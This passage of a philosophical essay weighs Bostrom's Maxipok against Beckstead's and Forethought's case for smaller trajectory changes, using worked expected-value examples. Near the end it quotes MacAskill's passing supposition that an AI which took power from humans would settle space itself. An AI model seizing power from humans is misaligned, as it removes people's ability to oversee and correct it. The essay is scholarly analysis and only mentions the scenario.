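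If future centuries are on average as good as this one, lowering the risk of extinction by one in a million adds 100 centuries' worth of value, while making the present century twice as good adds only one. But making the whole future a millionth better would also add 100 centuries' worth. Bostrom's two comparisons don't cover this kind of change. Beckstead suggests that teaching the next generation slightly better moral values might have such an effect.

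He therefore replaces the end of the argument:

4′. Some of our actions change the world's trajectory, in expectation, by an amount that isn't ridiculously small.

If maximising humanity's potential matters most, and some actions change humanity's trajectory enough to affect that potential, then what we should do depends mainly on how our actions change that trajectory.

6′. So the best thing to do depends mainly on how our actions change the trajectory.

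The new conclusion, 6′, is weaker than the old one, 6. On Beckstead's usage, preventing an existential catastrophe is a trajectory change, so if 6 is true, 6′ is true as well. But 6′ could be true without 6, if the best opportunities lay in smaller changes. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that effects on existential risk mainly decide what is best, a 20% chance that other trajectory changes matter at least as much, and a 30% chance that neither is right. They should then give 6 a probability of 50% and 6′ 70%.

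Claim 6′ is more probable than claim 6 but, as Beckstead acknowledges, "less focused". Someone who accepts only 6′ must consider schools, constitutions, moral philosophy and much else, as well as the threats to humanity's survival or potential that 6 focuses on.

### Bigger problems and better projects

Effort spent on small lasting changes could do as much expected good as the same effort spent on preventing extinction. This is different from claiming that a small lasting change is as bad as extinction, which is false because permanently losing a millionth of the future's value is only a millionth as bad as losing all of it. Similarly, a house may lose far more heat through its walls than under its front door, but a strip of foam along the door may still save more heat for each pound spent than insulating the walls.

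Suppose humanity has a 90% chance of survival, a surviving future is worth *V*, and extinction is worth zero. Two projects cost the same. Project A cuts the risk of extinction by one in ten million. Project B leaves the risk alone but makes every surviving future one millionth better. Their expected benefits are

project A: 0.0000001 × *V* = 1 × 10⁻⁷ *V*

project B: 0.9 × 0.000001 × *V* = 9 × 10⁻⁷ *V*.

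Project B is worth nine times as much, even after allowing for the 10% chance that humanity dies out and gets no benefit from it.

The case is a counterexample to a precise version of Maxipok. *Beyond Existential Risk* restates the rule as the claim that, in the decisions that matter most for the long-term future, any action with close to the best overall impact must also have close to the best existential impact. For instance, an action that achieves 90% of the greatest possible overall impact might have to achieve 88% of the greatest possible existential impact. If A and B were the only options in such a decision, B would have the best overall impact but no existential impact.

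The numbers are invented, however, and small changes to them reverse the result. Project A would be slightly better than B if it cut the risk by one in a million, or if B's improvement had only a one in ten chance of lasting. Beckstead concludes that the comparison depends on practical details: how much effort already goes into each problem, how hard it is to make progress, how much good extra money would do, and whether some part of the problem offers especially good opportunities.

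The answer can also change as people spend more. Greaves and Tarsney point out that the standard case for reducing risks from new technology is about additional money at today's low levels of spending. It doesn't establish how fast the benefits decline as spending grows. If the world spent 2% of its income on well-chosen safety projects, the next project might no longer be better than the alternatives.

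In Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), MacAskill tries to make this comparison for real problems. He supposes that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century and that, if it survives, the future will be only 10% as good as the best feasible one. The expected value of the future is then 8% of the best feasible value. Eliminating the 20% risk would raise it to 10%, and so would making surviving futures 12.5% as good as the best instead of 10%. Making them as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain 36 times as large as that from eliminating the risk.

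This shows only that mediocre futures are the bigger problem, and Beckstead warned against the same kind of argument when it favored work on survival. Forethought therefore also considers how neglected the two problems are. The US government values a life at about $10 million when deciding how much to spend on safety. At that rate, Americans would pay over $1 trillion to remove a 0.1 percentage point risk of a catastrophe that would kill them all. Nobody expects them to spend that much, but fear of death should lead people to spend more as the dangers become clearer. Very few people feel as strongly about what happens in distant star systems. Forethought guesses that work on improving surviving futures is 10 to 100 times as neglected as work on survival.

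It is less clear whether such work can succeed, and Forethought considers this the weakest part of its case. Good rules for settling space would need many governments to agree on them, whereas a single foundation can stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic. Some of the work might also take too long to affect decisions about advanced AI.

MacAskill claims only that improving futures in which humanity survives is "in the same ballpark of priority" as ensuring survival. Forethought puts the difference in scale at roughly a hundredfold. Combined with its guess about neglect, that favours work on better futures by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. MacAskill's modest conclusion makes sense only if this work may be far harder than work on survival, or if the guesses may be far too generous.

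### Bostrom's reply

In his reply to Beckstead, Bostrom first remarked that anyone can make a principle more probable by weakening it. A principle weakened far enough becomes "do what is best", which is hard to deny but gives no guidance. He wrote that a philosopher could stop there, "having achieved perfect sterility", but that finding something useful requires looking at the world as well as at concepts. Bostrom had presented Maxipok as a "strongly action-guiding principle", and he was reluctant to exchange it for something vaguer.

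The remark is a fair warning, but 6′ still rules out choosing between projects mainly by how much good they do in the next few decades. Although 6 would be a convenient conclusion, the vagueness of 6′ is no reason to believe it. That conclusion rests on step 5, so if step 5 lacks support, 6 does too.

If Maxipok is only a rule of thumb, as Bostrom said, its usefulness matters more. A commenter on *Against Maxipok* argues that a rule of thumb can't be true or false, and should be judged by whether people who follow it do better than people who follow some other rule. Before giving it up, this commenter would want proof that better projects exist and practical advice on finding them. The case of A and B includes no such advice. Another commenter thinks Maxipok makes cooperation easier, because rival governments might agree not to end the world but would struggle to agree on which values to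 make permanent.

Bostrom's second point was that many trajectory changes are already existential catastrophes, which leaves only the smaller ones in dispute. His third was that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely futures fall into two groups, very good and very bad. If they are spread evenly between the extremes, people need "a more complicated calculation". He observed that extinction fits this two-group pattern well, and mentioned the idea that many sufficiently good civilisations would gradually approach the best possible path.

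He also conceded that the world's values and its ability to coordinate might vary by degrees, and that the value of the long-term future might vary with them. He suggested trying to create a civilisation that people could trust to resolve moral uncertainty where possible, and to find widely acceptable compromises where not. Following that suggestion would probably involve much the same work as Beckstead recommends.

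Beckstead agreed that the third point raises the key question. If nearly all surviving civilisations end up close to the best possible outcome, smaller trajectory changes can add little value. But he answered that unless we can be highly confident of this, the astronomical waste argument alone can't make us confident that reducing existential risk should come first.

Suppose there is an 80% chance that all surviving civilisations converge on the same outcome whatever we do, in which case project B achieves nothing. The remaining 20% chance still makes B worth 1.8 times as much as project A. If the other numbers stay the same, A is better only if the chance of convergence is at least 89%.

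Bostrom's last point was that Maxipok doesn't favour direct methods of reducing existential risk over indirect ones. Someone might build defences against asteroids, for example, but might do more good indirectly. Beckstead added a note to his post to make this clear.

### Broad and targeted strategies

Beckstead still thought that his amendment favoured less direct methods. In his thesis, he contrasts targeted strategies, which aim at specific effects on the far future, with broad ones, which rely on the unforeseeable benefits that spread from ordinary improvements. Deflecting an asteroid is very targeted, improving education for talented children is very broad, and teaching children to be good stewards of the future is in between.

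The EA Forum's *Broad vs. narrow interventions* divides this contrast into two distinctions. An intervention is direct or indirect depending on how many steps lead to the result, and narrow or broad depending on how many routes lead there. For example, a bed net prevents malaria by a single route with few steps, while promoting peace could reduce existential risk by many routes, each with many steps.

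Beckstead argues for a broad approach because smaller trajectory changes are hard to predict. People can list the largest existential risks and study ways to reduce each one, but there are far too many possible smaller trajectory changes to list, and few are recognisable in advance. Nobody could have foreseen the effects of Jesus's life. The men who wrote the US Constitution could tell that their decisions might matter for a long time, but it would have been hard to say which clauses would do the most good. Beckstead reasons that the less we can predict, the less our plans should depend on specific predictions. He therefore suggests improving education, parenting, science and politics, and spreading humanitarian values, in the hope of causing many small beneficial changes.

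Broad work on the far future could lead to quite different choices than ordinary charity would. Hospice care, for example, helps people greatly but probably has few effects on later generations, whereas better computers may have many.

History seems to offer some support. Beckstead imagines a person in 1500 who reads a story about a telephone and wants people in the future to make good use of fast long-distance communication. He knows nothing about how a telephone might work, so trying to design one would be pointless. He would do better to become a teacher or resist political and religious threats to science. The writer Gwern Branwen, also quoted on the EA Forum, imagines an Englishman of the same period who wants to save humanity from destruction and so spends his life researching the Devil and the Apocalypse. He would have contributed more by investing his money or making a scientific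 discovery.

These stories rely on hindsight about which broad efforts turned out well. Many people in 1500 would have said that the best way to prepare for the future was to spread the true faith, and they would have disagreed violently about which faith was true.

Ord replies that our situation differs from that of people in 1500. Most existential risk now comes from technologies developed since about the mid-twentieth century, so we know far more about the dangers than anyone could have then. He adds that broad work receives tens of thousands of times as much funding as targeted work. If the benefit of an extra pound falls in proportion to the money already spent, broad work would have to be tens of thousands of times better in other respects to match targeted work.

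That comparison lumps together all the world's spending on broad improvements, and some of them get little money. Greaves and Tarsney consider long-term forecasting neglected, and they find one proposal for improving health systems convincing. More than half of the world's countries fall short of international minimum standards for detecting and controlling disease. Raising them all to those standards would help stop a pandemic wherever it began. On most published estimates of the risk of extinction from pandemics, this would save more lives per dollar in expectation than handing out bed nets, even counting only lives saved by making extinction less likely.

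Greaves and Tarsney are much less sure about attempts to improve the world's values or institutions permanently. Talented people have worked on these for thousands of years, often against one another, and no clear mechanism makes an improvement last as extinction does. Any estimate of the benefits also depends on "squishy" probabilities, on which reasonable people can differ widely. Greaves and Tarsney suggest assuming that any one choice barely affects humanity's long-term prospects unless there is strong evidence otherwise.

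Beckstead's own premise makes this problem worse. If nobody can foresee the small trajectory changes that a reform will cause, it is hard to know that they will be good. Suppose project B is a broad reform with a 51% chance of making surviving futures a millionth better and a 49% chance of making them a millionth worse. Its expected benefit is

0.9 × (0.51 − 0.49) × 0.000001 × *V* = 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ *V*,

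less than a fifth of the benefit of project A. To match A, the reform would need about a 56% chance of doing good rather than harm. That may sound like a modest requirement, but it applies to the reform's effects over the whole future, and hardly anyone could claim to know those.

Beckstead acknowledged that targeted strategies are often speculative and have many steps, and that broad ones depend on assumptions about distant effects whose size is extremely hard to estimate. He asked only that people take broad strategies more seriously.

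His amendment doesn't depend on them. People can try to prevent extinction broadly, by promoting peace, and they can pursue smaller trajectory changes in a targeted way. More recent supporters of trajectory changes have often taken the targeted approach. Forethought, for example, notes that many people worry about autocracy but very few work on preventing military coups that rely on AI. A specific proposal like that is easier to assess than a general improvement in education, though its effects on the far future may be just as uncertain.

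### The two premises in dispute

Work on smaller trajectory changes, whether broad or targeted, can compete with existential risk reduction only if two premises are true. The first is that futures in which humanity survives differ substantially in value and that people today can affect which one comes about. Anyone who accepts Dichotomy, the claim that nearly all likely futures are either very good or close to worthless, will reject this premise. The second is that changes smaller than an existential catastrophe can last for a large part of the future.

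Project B is worth as much as estimated only if surviving civilisations can differ in how good they end up and B's improvement lasts. If they all end up equally good, B does no lasting good. If they differ but the improvement fades after 1,000 years of a billion-year future, B is worth about a millionth of the original estimate, and Project A is worth over 100,000 times as much as B.

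## Whether surviving futures are nearly all very good or nearly worthless

Bostrom hinted at Dichotomy in his 2013 reply to Beckstead. MacAskill and Assadi spend most of *Beyond Existential Risk* arguing against Dichotomy because they see it as the main defence of Maxipok.

### From Dichotomy to Maxipok

MacAskill and Assadi consider how much intelligent life from Earth changes the value of the universe, leaving out whatever aliens do. Dichotomy is the view that this difference will almost certainly fall into one of two clusters, near zero or at some high value. On this view, people can make the high cluster more likely, but they cannot bring about a future outside both clusters.

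Under their precise version of Maxipok, for instance, an action with 90% of the greatest possible overall impact must also have at least 88% of the greatest possible existential impact.

Getting from Dichotomy to Maxipok also requires assuming that people can meaningfully change the probability of catastrophe and that differences within a cluster are very small compared with the gap between the clusters.

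Suppose catastrophes are worth 0, surviving futures are worth between 99 and 100, and humanity has an 80% chance of survival. The best available action would raise that chance to 90% and also lift surviving futures from 99 to 100. Its two impacts are

existential impact = 0.1 × 99 = 9.9

trajectory impact = 0.9 × 1 = 0.9,

which makes 10.8 overall. Any action that achieves 90% of this gains at least 9.72. At most 0.9 of that can be trajectory impact, so at least 8.82 must be existential impact, which is 89% of the maximum. Maxipok therefore holds.

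The first assumption is easy to overlook. If nobody could raise the chance of survival by more than 0.1 percentage points, the greatest possible existential impact would be about 0.1. Raising the value of surviving futures from 99 to 100 would then be worth about eight times as much, even though the clusters would be just as far apart.

MacAskill and Assadi don't dispute either assumption, so their case against Maxipok depends on whether Dichotomy is true. There are three serious arguments for Dichotomy, although it may seem obviously false. For example, if one person ruled the world permanently, the future could be anything from terrible to wonderful, depending on what that person wanted.

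### Convergence on one kind of society

The first is that reasonably good civilisations keep improving until they are nearly as good as possible. MacAskill and Assadi interpret this to mean that any civilisation good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value will go on to achieve 90%. They compare this to an object passing a planet, which either escapes the planet's gravity or gets pulled in.

In the extreme version, nearly all surviving civilisations end up as the same kind of society. People might all discover what is right and act on it, or cultural evolution might push every civilisation into the same mediocre arrangement. In either case, smaller trajectory changes would achieve little.

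The immortal dictator is a counterexample to the extreme version. Rivals can't outcompete someone who holds all the power, so evolutionary pressure doesn't determine what the dictator does. Convergence would require every such dictator to find out what is good and then pursue it. But a dictator might find out and not care, or might avoid hearing moral arguments for fear of being persuaded to change plans.

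Societies without a dictator could also miss the best outcome. People might make moral mistakes, put their own interests first or be constrained by earlier decisions. But they might also understand the evolutionary pressures they face well enough to agree to resist them.

A better argument for convergence starts from what people do as they get richer. Suppose someone's preferences have the form

*U* = *f*(*x*) + *g*(*y*),

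where *x* is what they spend on themselves and *y* is what they spend on doing good. Each extra pound spent on themselves adds less than the one before, but each extra pound spent on doing good adds about as much as the last. Economists call such preferences quasilinear.

For example, let *f*(*x*) = 1,000 × ln(*x*) and *g*(*y*) = *y*. An extra pound of personal spending adds 1,000/*x*, and an extra pound of good works adds 1. This person spends the first £1,000 on themselves and the rest on doing good. With £2,000 they give away half, and with £1 million they give away 99.9%. Someone who cares a thousand times less about doing good would also give away 99.9% if they had £1 billion. In a civilisation with the resources of whole galaxies, even weak moral preferences could therefore determine how people use nearly everything.

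MacAskill and Assadi reply that some selfish preferences don't level off either. A person might want to live as long as possible, or to collect as many star systems as they can. Competition for status has a similar effect. Someone who wants to be the richest person alive will stop wanting more once they are, but if many people want this, each has to keep accumulating wealth to compete with the others. People with mistaken moral views might also devote galaxies to building temples to their god.

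A commenter on *Against Maxipok* tries to answer the last objection, which is the most damaging. The commenter argues that people who want to do whatever is good, whatever that turns out to be, are trying to answer the same question. If they pool their evidence, agreement theorems in probability theory suggest that their opinions will converge, and so will the futures they build. This doesn't apply to people with different fixed goals. If some want to help chickens and others want to help cows, no amount of information will make them agree.

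The standard agreement theorems assume that people start from the same prior probabilities, and many moral disagreements seem to be about those starting points. The argument also applies only to people who want to do good in this open-ended way, and nobody knows how much of the future those people will control. The argument does show that people can converge without starting from the same moral opinions.

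Another doubt is whether reflection leads to correct moral views. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, a forum post about a series of essays by MacAskill and his colleagues, objects that the series takes this for granted. The post suggests that someone unsure whether civilisations will converge on the right values should encourage later generations to reflect.

### An upper limit on value

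The second argument for Dichotomy is that a nearly ideal future is easy to achieve. MacAskill and Assadi describe Common-sense utopia, a future in which a hundred billion people live at any time, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Wars have ended, nature has recovered and animals hardly suffer. Most people would not swap a guarantee of this future for a 0.1% chance of something even better and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. If that preference is right, no future can be a thousand times as good as Common-sense utopia.

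We can make sense of this intuition by supposing that value has an upper limit. As total wellbeing grows, each addition adds less value, and the world's value approaches the limit. A limit also avoids fanaticism, in which a tiny chance of a sufficiently enormous benefit outweighs any certain loss.

The limit has to be in the right place. For illustration, let *W* be total wellbeing and let *B* be a number that sets how quickly value levels off, with

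value = *W* / (*W* + *B*).

The value can never exceed 1. Suppose total wellbeing so far is 1 unit and a typical surviving future would bring the total to a million units.

- If *B* is 0.01, the world has already reached 99% of the limit, and there is little reason to care about the long-term future.
- If *B* is a billion, the typical future reaches only 0.1% of the limit, and a future twice as large is nearly twice as good.
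- If *B* is 1,000, the world so far has reached 0.1% of the limit, and the typical future and the one twice as large both reach more than 99.8%.

Only the last case supports Dichotomy. MacAskill and Assadi say the limit must fall within a relatively small range. In this example, the range for *B* is about 10 to about 100,000, which is not especially small. The range would be smaller if some surviving futures were much more modest.

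A harder problem is that *W* should presumably include everyone in the universe. If aliens have already produced a trillion units, then with *B* at 1,000 the limit is almost reached, and nothing humans do will change total value much. Over the small stretch of the curve that humans can affect, it is nearly straight, so a second million units from humanity adds over 99.999% as much as the first. Someone who accepts the limit should then choose between most futures much as if there were no limit. It also seems odd that the happiness of ancient or alien societies should affect what is best to do today.

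Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill, considers a version that avoids this problem by applying the limit to the difference humanity makes. Such views have other technical faults; for instance, they can favour one option over another that offers at least as good a chance of reaching every level of overall value.

Views that put a limit on value must also combine good things with bad things. One method is to total the goods and bads separately, apply a limit to each total, and then combine the results. Suppose Common-sense utopia, in a single star system, gets more than halfway to the limit on goods, and the same amount of bads gets equally far towards the limit on bads. If people settle 10²² star systems and only one part in 10²² of what they create is bad, there is one star system's worth of bads. An almost perfect future then loses more than half of the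 achievable value, however good the rest of it is.

The other method is to subtract the bads from the goods before applying the limit. This makes nearly ideal futures easy to reach, but it has a strange consequence. If a million galaxies of misery were exactly balanced by many more galaxies of happiness, the whole would be no better than extinction, yet adding one Common-sense utopia around one star would turn it into one of the best possible futures.

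Even if goodness has a suitable limit, the badness of some futures is a problem for Dichotomy. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a future, Common-sense Infernotopia, in which the resources of the solar system support a huge number of beings in lifelong agony. Someone could gamble on a technology that would either end civilisation painlessly or create ten times as many victims. If ten times as many victims is ten times as bad, the gamble is worth taking only if the chance of a painless end is above 90%. They find this at least fairly plausible and conclude that badness has no lower limit.

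Bad futures could then vary enormously in value, with no reason to expect them to cluster, and making one of them less bad could be very valuable. Survival might even be bad in expectation. If the happiness of one star system nearly reaches the upper limit, 10²² star systems of misery would be more than 10²² times as bad as the best future is good. Even a one in 10²² chance of that outcome would outweigh all the good futures together. Someone who believed this would have no reason to follow Maxipok.

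A commenter on *Against Maxipok* doubts that the future will contain vast numbers of miserable lives, since people who preferred death could end their lives. The commenter makes an exception for suffering that someone creates as a threat. But Forethought notes that tens of billions of farmed animals live in misery every year, and animals can't choose to end their lives. Future minds may not have that choice either.

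### The gap between the best uses of resources and the rest

The third argument is that the best way to use energy and matter may be so much better than any other that only a civilisation devoted to it achieves much. This argument doesn't depend on convergence or a limit on value. MacAskill and Assadi call whatever produces the most value per unit of resources "valorium". If pleasure is the only good, valorium might be whatever kind of computer generates the most pleasure per joule. A future full of valorium would be enormously good, and nearly every other future would be close to worthless in comparison.

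They call this claim Extremity of the Best and define it in four steps:

1. Estimate how efficiently future people are likely to use resources, meaning how much value each unit will produce, if humanity doesn't die out soon.
2. For the ordinary group, take all the uses with positive value, but leave out any that are at least 90% as efficient as the use at the 99.9th percentile.
3. For the best group, take the uses that are at least 90% as efficient as the most efficient use of all.
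4. Compare the averages. The claim is true if the ordinary group's average is less than a thousandth of the best group's.

The definition concerns likely uses rather than all possible ones. The fact that almost every possible arrangement of matter is worthless doesn't imply that people will probably choose a worthless one. General Motors makes working cars, even though almost no possible arrangement of metal is a working car.

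Showing that a few uses are much better than most doesn't establish the claim, which depends on how much better they are. Suppose efficiency follows a log-normal distribution, in which most values are small and a few are very large, and that only one use in a million would reach the maximum. If the logarithm of efficiency has a standard deviation of 1, the best use is about 70 times as efficient as the average one. If the standard deviation is 2, it is about 2,000 times as efficient. The claim is true only in the second case, and nobody has data precise enough to tell which case is correct.

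Some people report extraordinarily intense experiences. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy of love, and Dostoevsky said that a few seconds of bliss during his epileptic seizures were worth ten years. Forethought suspects both of exaggerating. In one survey, over half the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as the next. A factor of two is far smaller than a factor of a thousand, though many respondents gave ratios much higher than two.

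Research on perception points in the other direction. People's sense of brightness, loudness or weight grows roughly with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, so each doubling adds about the same amount, and some evidence suggests that pleasure works similarly. MacAskill and Assadi think both findings could be true. Holding newborn twins may be less than twice as good as holding one baby, but holding one baby may still be many orders of magnitude better than eating ice cream.

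They also propose a test that readers can try on themselves. Would you prefer ten years as good as the best moments of your life, or three days of the best experience any being could have, followed by a neutral existence for the rest of the ten years? Three days is about a 1,200th of ten years. Anyone who chooses the ten years implicitly denies that the best possible experience is more than about 1,200 times as good as their own best moments.

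People may be bad at imagining how good experiences could be. Extreme pain would have been more useful in human evolution than extreme joy, because an animal can lose all chance of reproducing in a minute but can't gain anything comparable so quickly. Differently designed minds might feel joy as intense as the worst human pain. And if knowledge or beauty is good in itself, it's hard to see how anyone could measure whether the deepest appreciation of beauty is a thousand times as good as enjoying a sunset.

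MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic about Extremity of the Best, the claim that the best uses of resources are far better than most others. One commenter on *Against Maxipok* thinks the claim is very likely true.

### A narrow target without two clusters

Forethought is more confident that great futures are hard to reach. It calls a future mostly great if it is worth at least half as much as the best one humanity could realistically achieve. It concludes that on most plausible moral views, only a narrow range of futures qualify. For example, if value grows in proportion to resources, a perfect civilisation confined to our galaxy would achieve only about one 20-billionth of the possible value, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach.

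A single mistake could also spoil an otherwise wonderful future. Later generations might fill the universe with blissful minds that have no freedom or friendships, when those turn out to matter, or build rich, striving societies when only pleasure matters. The people living with such a mistake might be content. Forethought points out that slavery and the subjugation of women often didn't seem wrong at the time, sometimes even to the victims.

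A simple model shows how such mistakes combine. Suppose the value of the future is the product of several independent factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average value of the future is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.03,

while the best future in a thousand is worth about 0.48.

Most futures miss a narrow target, but a future can miss it and still have a good deal of value, so a narrow target does not by itself support Dichotomy. The table divides the futures in the five-factor model by how they compare with the one worth 0.48.

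| Value compared with the best future in a thousand | Share of all futures | Share of expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Less than a tenth | 81% | 27% |
| Between a tenth and a half | 18% | 56% |
| More than a half | 1.5% | 16% |

Most futures are poor by this standard, and very few are mostly great. Yet more than half of the expected value is in the middle group, which should hardly exist if Dichotomy is true. Small improvements also matter, because raising any one factor by 1% in every future raises expected value by 1%.

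The number of factors is a guess. A more serious fault, according to the forum post *Thoughts on William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, is that factors between 0 and 1 can never produce a future worse than nothing, although people might spread suffering wildlife across the universe or mistreat vast numbers of digital minds. Adding such futures would extend the range of outcomes below zero, so the model's outcomes would be even further from forming two clusters.

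The best future might come about if many people try to create it, even though it would be very unlikely to arise by chance. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, but aeroplanes are common because engineers aim to build them.

Moorhouse, in *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, says that views that imply great futures are easy to reach are less tenable than they first appear but "not totally doomed". For example, a person's values might be so easy to satisfy that those who control the future would agree to satisfy them as part of a trade. He also warns against thinking of a future as barren because it achieves only a tiny fraction of what was possible, since it could still contain far more joy and discovery than the world has ever had.

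Another participant in the thread asks why anyone should aim for an ideal that humanity will probably miss, and would rather steer society towards conditions that are very good, fairly easy to reach and hard to lose. That would be a poor strategy if Dichotomy were true, because good but imperfect futures would be either impossible or almost worthless.

### Dividing resources among groups

Suppose Extremity of the Best is true and the best uses of resources are 1,000 times as good as the rest. MacAskill and Assadi argue that the future could still have almost any value between zero and the maximum, because different groups may control different parts of it. If one group uses 20% of all star systems in the best way and everyone else uses theirs in ordinary ways, the future achieves

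0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.001 ≈ 0.2

of the possible value. With 21% of the star systems, it would achieve about 0.21. Slightly increasing the influence of people with better values before anyone settles space could therefore make the whole future about 5% better. Individuals may also split their own resources between selfish projects and good ones.

The same point counts against convergence, since some groups may never join the others in building good societies. This matters less if value has a low upper limit, because even a small share of resources might then be enough to reach it. But other groups might create bad things, and if badness has no limit, no amount of good could fully offset them.

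A commenter on *Against Maxipok* argues that dividing space among enough groups would support Dichotomy. On this view, with thousands of territories, good and bad luck would average out, nearly all surviving futures would be about equally good, and the main task would be to avoid extinction before the division. The arithmetic is right if the territories' outcomes are independent. If each territory has a 20% chance of using its resources in the best way, the share that does so will typically differ from 20% by about 18 percentage points with five territories and by only 0.4 points with 10,000.

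Averaging removes the effects of luck, but not of causes that all the territories share. If better education or fairer rules before the division raised each territory's chance from 20% to 21%, the average would rise to 21% however many territories there were. Dichotomy requires that no action could do this. The commenter also suggests that the average would be hard to influence. That may be true, but this practical difficulty is not a reason to expect two clusters.

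A different commenter thinks the share of resources put to their best uses matters more than almost anything else. On this view, only a thorough process of collective reflection could find those uses, and a future without one would probably achieve close to nothing. With such a process, the future's value would depend on how much of the universe people used as the process recommended. This view comes close to Dichotomy for a civilisation that never reflects, but one that does reflect could end up anywhere between nearly worthless and very good.

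### Uncertainty and the views with the highest stakes

Nobody can be sure whether any of the three arguments for Dichotomy works, and MacAskill and Assadi think this uncertainty counts against Dichotomy. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of survival, and someone gives a 50% chance to each of two views. On the first, all surviving futures are worth 100. On the second, their values are spread evenly between 0 and 100. Then 40% of the total probability is spread across the whole range, so the distribution no longer has just two clusters.

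They admit that this is too quick, because the stakes might be much higher if Dichotomy is true. If the best futures would be worth 100,000 in that case and only 100 otherwise, nearly all the expected value would come from the possibility that Dichotomy is true. Someone maximising expected value should then act almost as if it were true. So they ask whether any of the three arguments implies such a difference in stakes.

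One possible argument for convergence is that civilisations will converge if there are objective moral truths, and that little is at stake if there aren't. MacAskill and Assadi reply that civilisations might not converge even if such truths exist, because people might ignore them or bind themselves in advance so that later moral discoveries couldn't change their plans. A commenter on *Against Maxipok* also rejects the claim that little is at stake without objective moral truths, because many philosophers who deny such truths still think helping the poor matters just as much.

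An upper limit on value doesn't seem to raise the stakes either. Checking this requires a common scale for different moral theories, and MacAskill and Assadi try five. On one scale, the distance between the best and worst possible outcomes is the same for every theory, and on another, some familiar difference is the same, such as how bad it is to stub a toe. On all five, the best futures are no better if value has a reasonable upper limit than if it has none.

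Extremity of the Best is harder to dismiss, because on some of these scales it does make the best futures more valuable. But then even more extreme versions should count for more still. Suppose someone gives a 90% chance to the best uses being 10 times as good as ordinary ones, 9% to 1,000 times and 0.9% to 100,000 times. These contribute

0.9 × 10 = 9

0.09 × 1,000 = 90

0.009 × 100,000 = 900

to the expected ratio. Each less likely possibility contributes more than the one before, and if the series continues, the total has no finite value. MacAskill and Assadi take this as a sign that something is wrong with the method of comparison. That is a reason for distrust, though it doesn't show which method is right.

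An example from Forethought shows how much depends on the method used to compare theories of value. Suppose the method sets the difference in value between extinction and the best achievable future to be the same under every theory. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than people had thought. Under this method, anyone unsure whether value has a limit should then have given the unlimited view less than a billionth of its former weight in familiar choices, which Forethought calls absurd.

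The paper finds two other methods more plausible, and both give more weight to theories without an upper limit on value when people choose among futures better than extinction. This gives Dichotomy little support. If value grows in proportion to resources, an extra 1% of the universe put to the best use is worth as much as any other 1%, so the argument from divided resources applies in full. The worry about high stakes may therefore strengthen the case for smaller trajectory changes.

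### A weaker version of Dichotomy

Cotton-Barratt gives the best defence of Maxipok published since *Beyond Existential Risk* in *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, but he finds the strict version of Dichotomy implausible and guesses that Bostrom wouldn't have accepted it either. He thinks MacAskill and Assadi needed such a strong form of Dichotomy only because they chose to attack such a strong form of Maxipok.

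His weaker claim is that most lock-ins that keep humanity from the best futures would leave less than a tenth of those futures' value, and so already count as existential catastrophes. He accepts exceptions, such as a universe split equally between a civilisation that uses its half well and one that doesn't. But he thinks a claim about most cases could be enough to guide many decisions.

The division of resources doesn't refute this version, because it allows for a few intermediate futures. The five-factor model gives it some support, since about four in five of the model's futures are worth less than a tenth of the best. However, counting futures is a poor guide to where effort should go. The less common futures in the middle of the table account for over half the expected value, and even a rare kind of lock-in could deserve attention if people could easily improve it.

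Cotton-Barratt has argued before that other rules of thumb might work better than Maxipok even if Dichotomy is roughly true.

Dichotomy implies Maxipok, given the two further assumptions. The strict form of Dichotomy is very hard to defend, because it says that no action could lead to an intermediate future, and the dictator and the divided universe both show how an action could do so. We have to judge, without measurements, how likely such futures are, how much better the best uses of resources are than the rest, and how to compare moral theories.

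In a forum comment, MacAskill gives a less than 1% chance that some event before 2100 will prevent life from Earth from ever spreading to the stars. One reason is that an artificial intelligence that took power from humans would almost certainly settle space itself. He gives an over 50% chance that an event will meaningfully affect the long-term value of civilisation, and a somewhat lower chance that one will do so predictably. If he is right, the stakes this century lie mostly in what kind of civilisation survives. Someone who accepts Cotton-Barratt's weaker Dichotomy could agree with both figures and still expect most of the bad outcomes to be existential catastrophes.

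## Whether anything short of extinction can last as long

A common objection to working on smaller trajectory changes is that their effects wash out, fading until they make no expected difference to the far future. A reform may last longer than the people who made it, but wars, new religions and new technologies will eventually remake whatever it changed. After 100,000 years, the world will probably be about as good as it would have been without the reform.

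Extinction seems to be the only change that can't be reversed, because it leaves nobody to reverse it, whereas people can overthrow a tyranny or repeal a bad law. If nothing else is permanent, anyone who cares mainly about the far future should work only on preventing extinction.

### A model of fading effects

How much fading matters depends on how fast it happens. Tarsney (2022), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, examines this by comparing two ways to spend $1 million. He estimates that spending it on public health in poor countries would provide 10,000 years of healthy life. The alternative is to fund work on existential risk, such as research on pandemics.

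He chooses figures that make the safety grant look bad. If everyone on Earth worked on nothing but survival for 1,000 years, he assumes, they would raise the chance of surviving those years by only one percentage point. A million dollars buys about 20,000 of the 10¹⁶ hours that humanity will work in that time, so it raises the chance of survival by

0.01 × 20,000 / 10¹⁶ = 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.

After the 1,000 years, the benefit lasts until some event cancels it. A later catastrophe might destroy the civilisation that the grant helped to save. Alternatively, another intelligent species might have evolved or arrived from space if humanity had died out, so there would have been a civilisation anyway. Let *r* be the yearly rate of such events, *p* the change in the chance of survival and *v* the value of a year of civilisation. The average wait for a cancelling event is 1/*r* years, so if humanity stays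 on Earth, the grant is worth about

*p* × *v* / *r*.

Take the value of the public health grant as one unit. Tarsney assumes that humanity goes on producing about six billion years of healthy life every year, which is 600,000 units. If cancelling events happen at a rate of one in a million a year, the safety grant is worth

2 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 600,000 / 0.000001 = 0.012 units,

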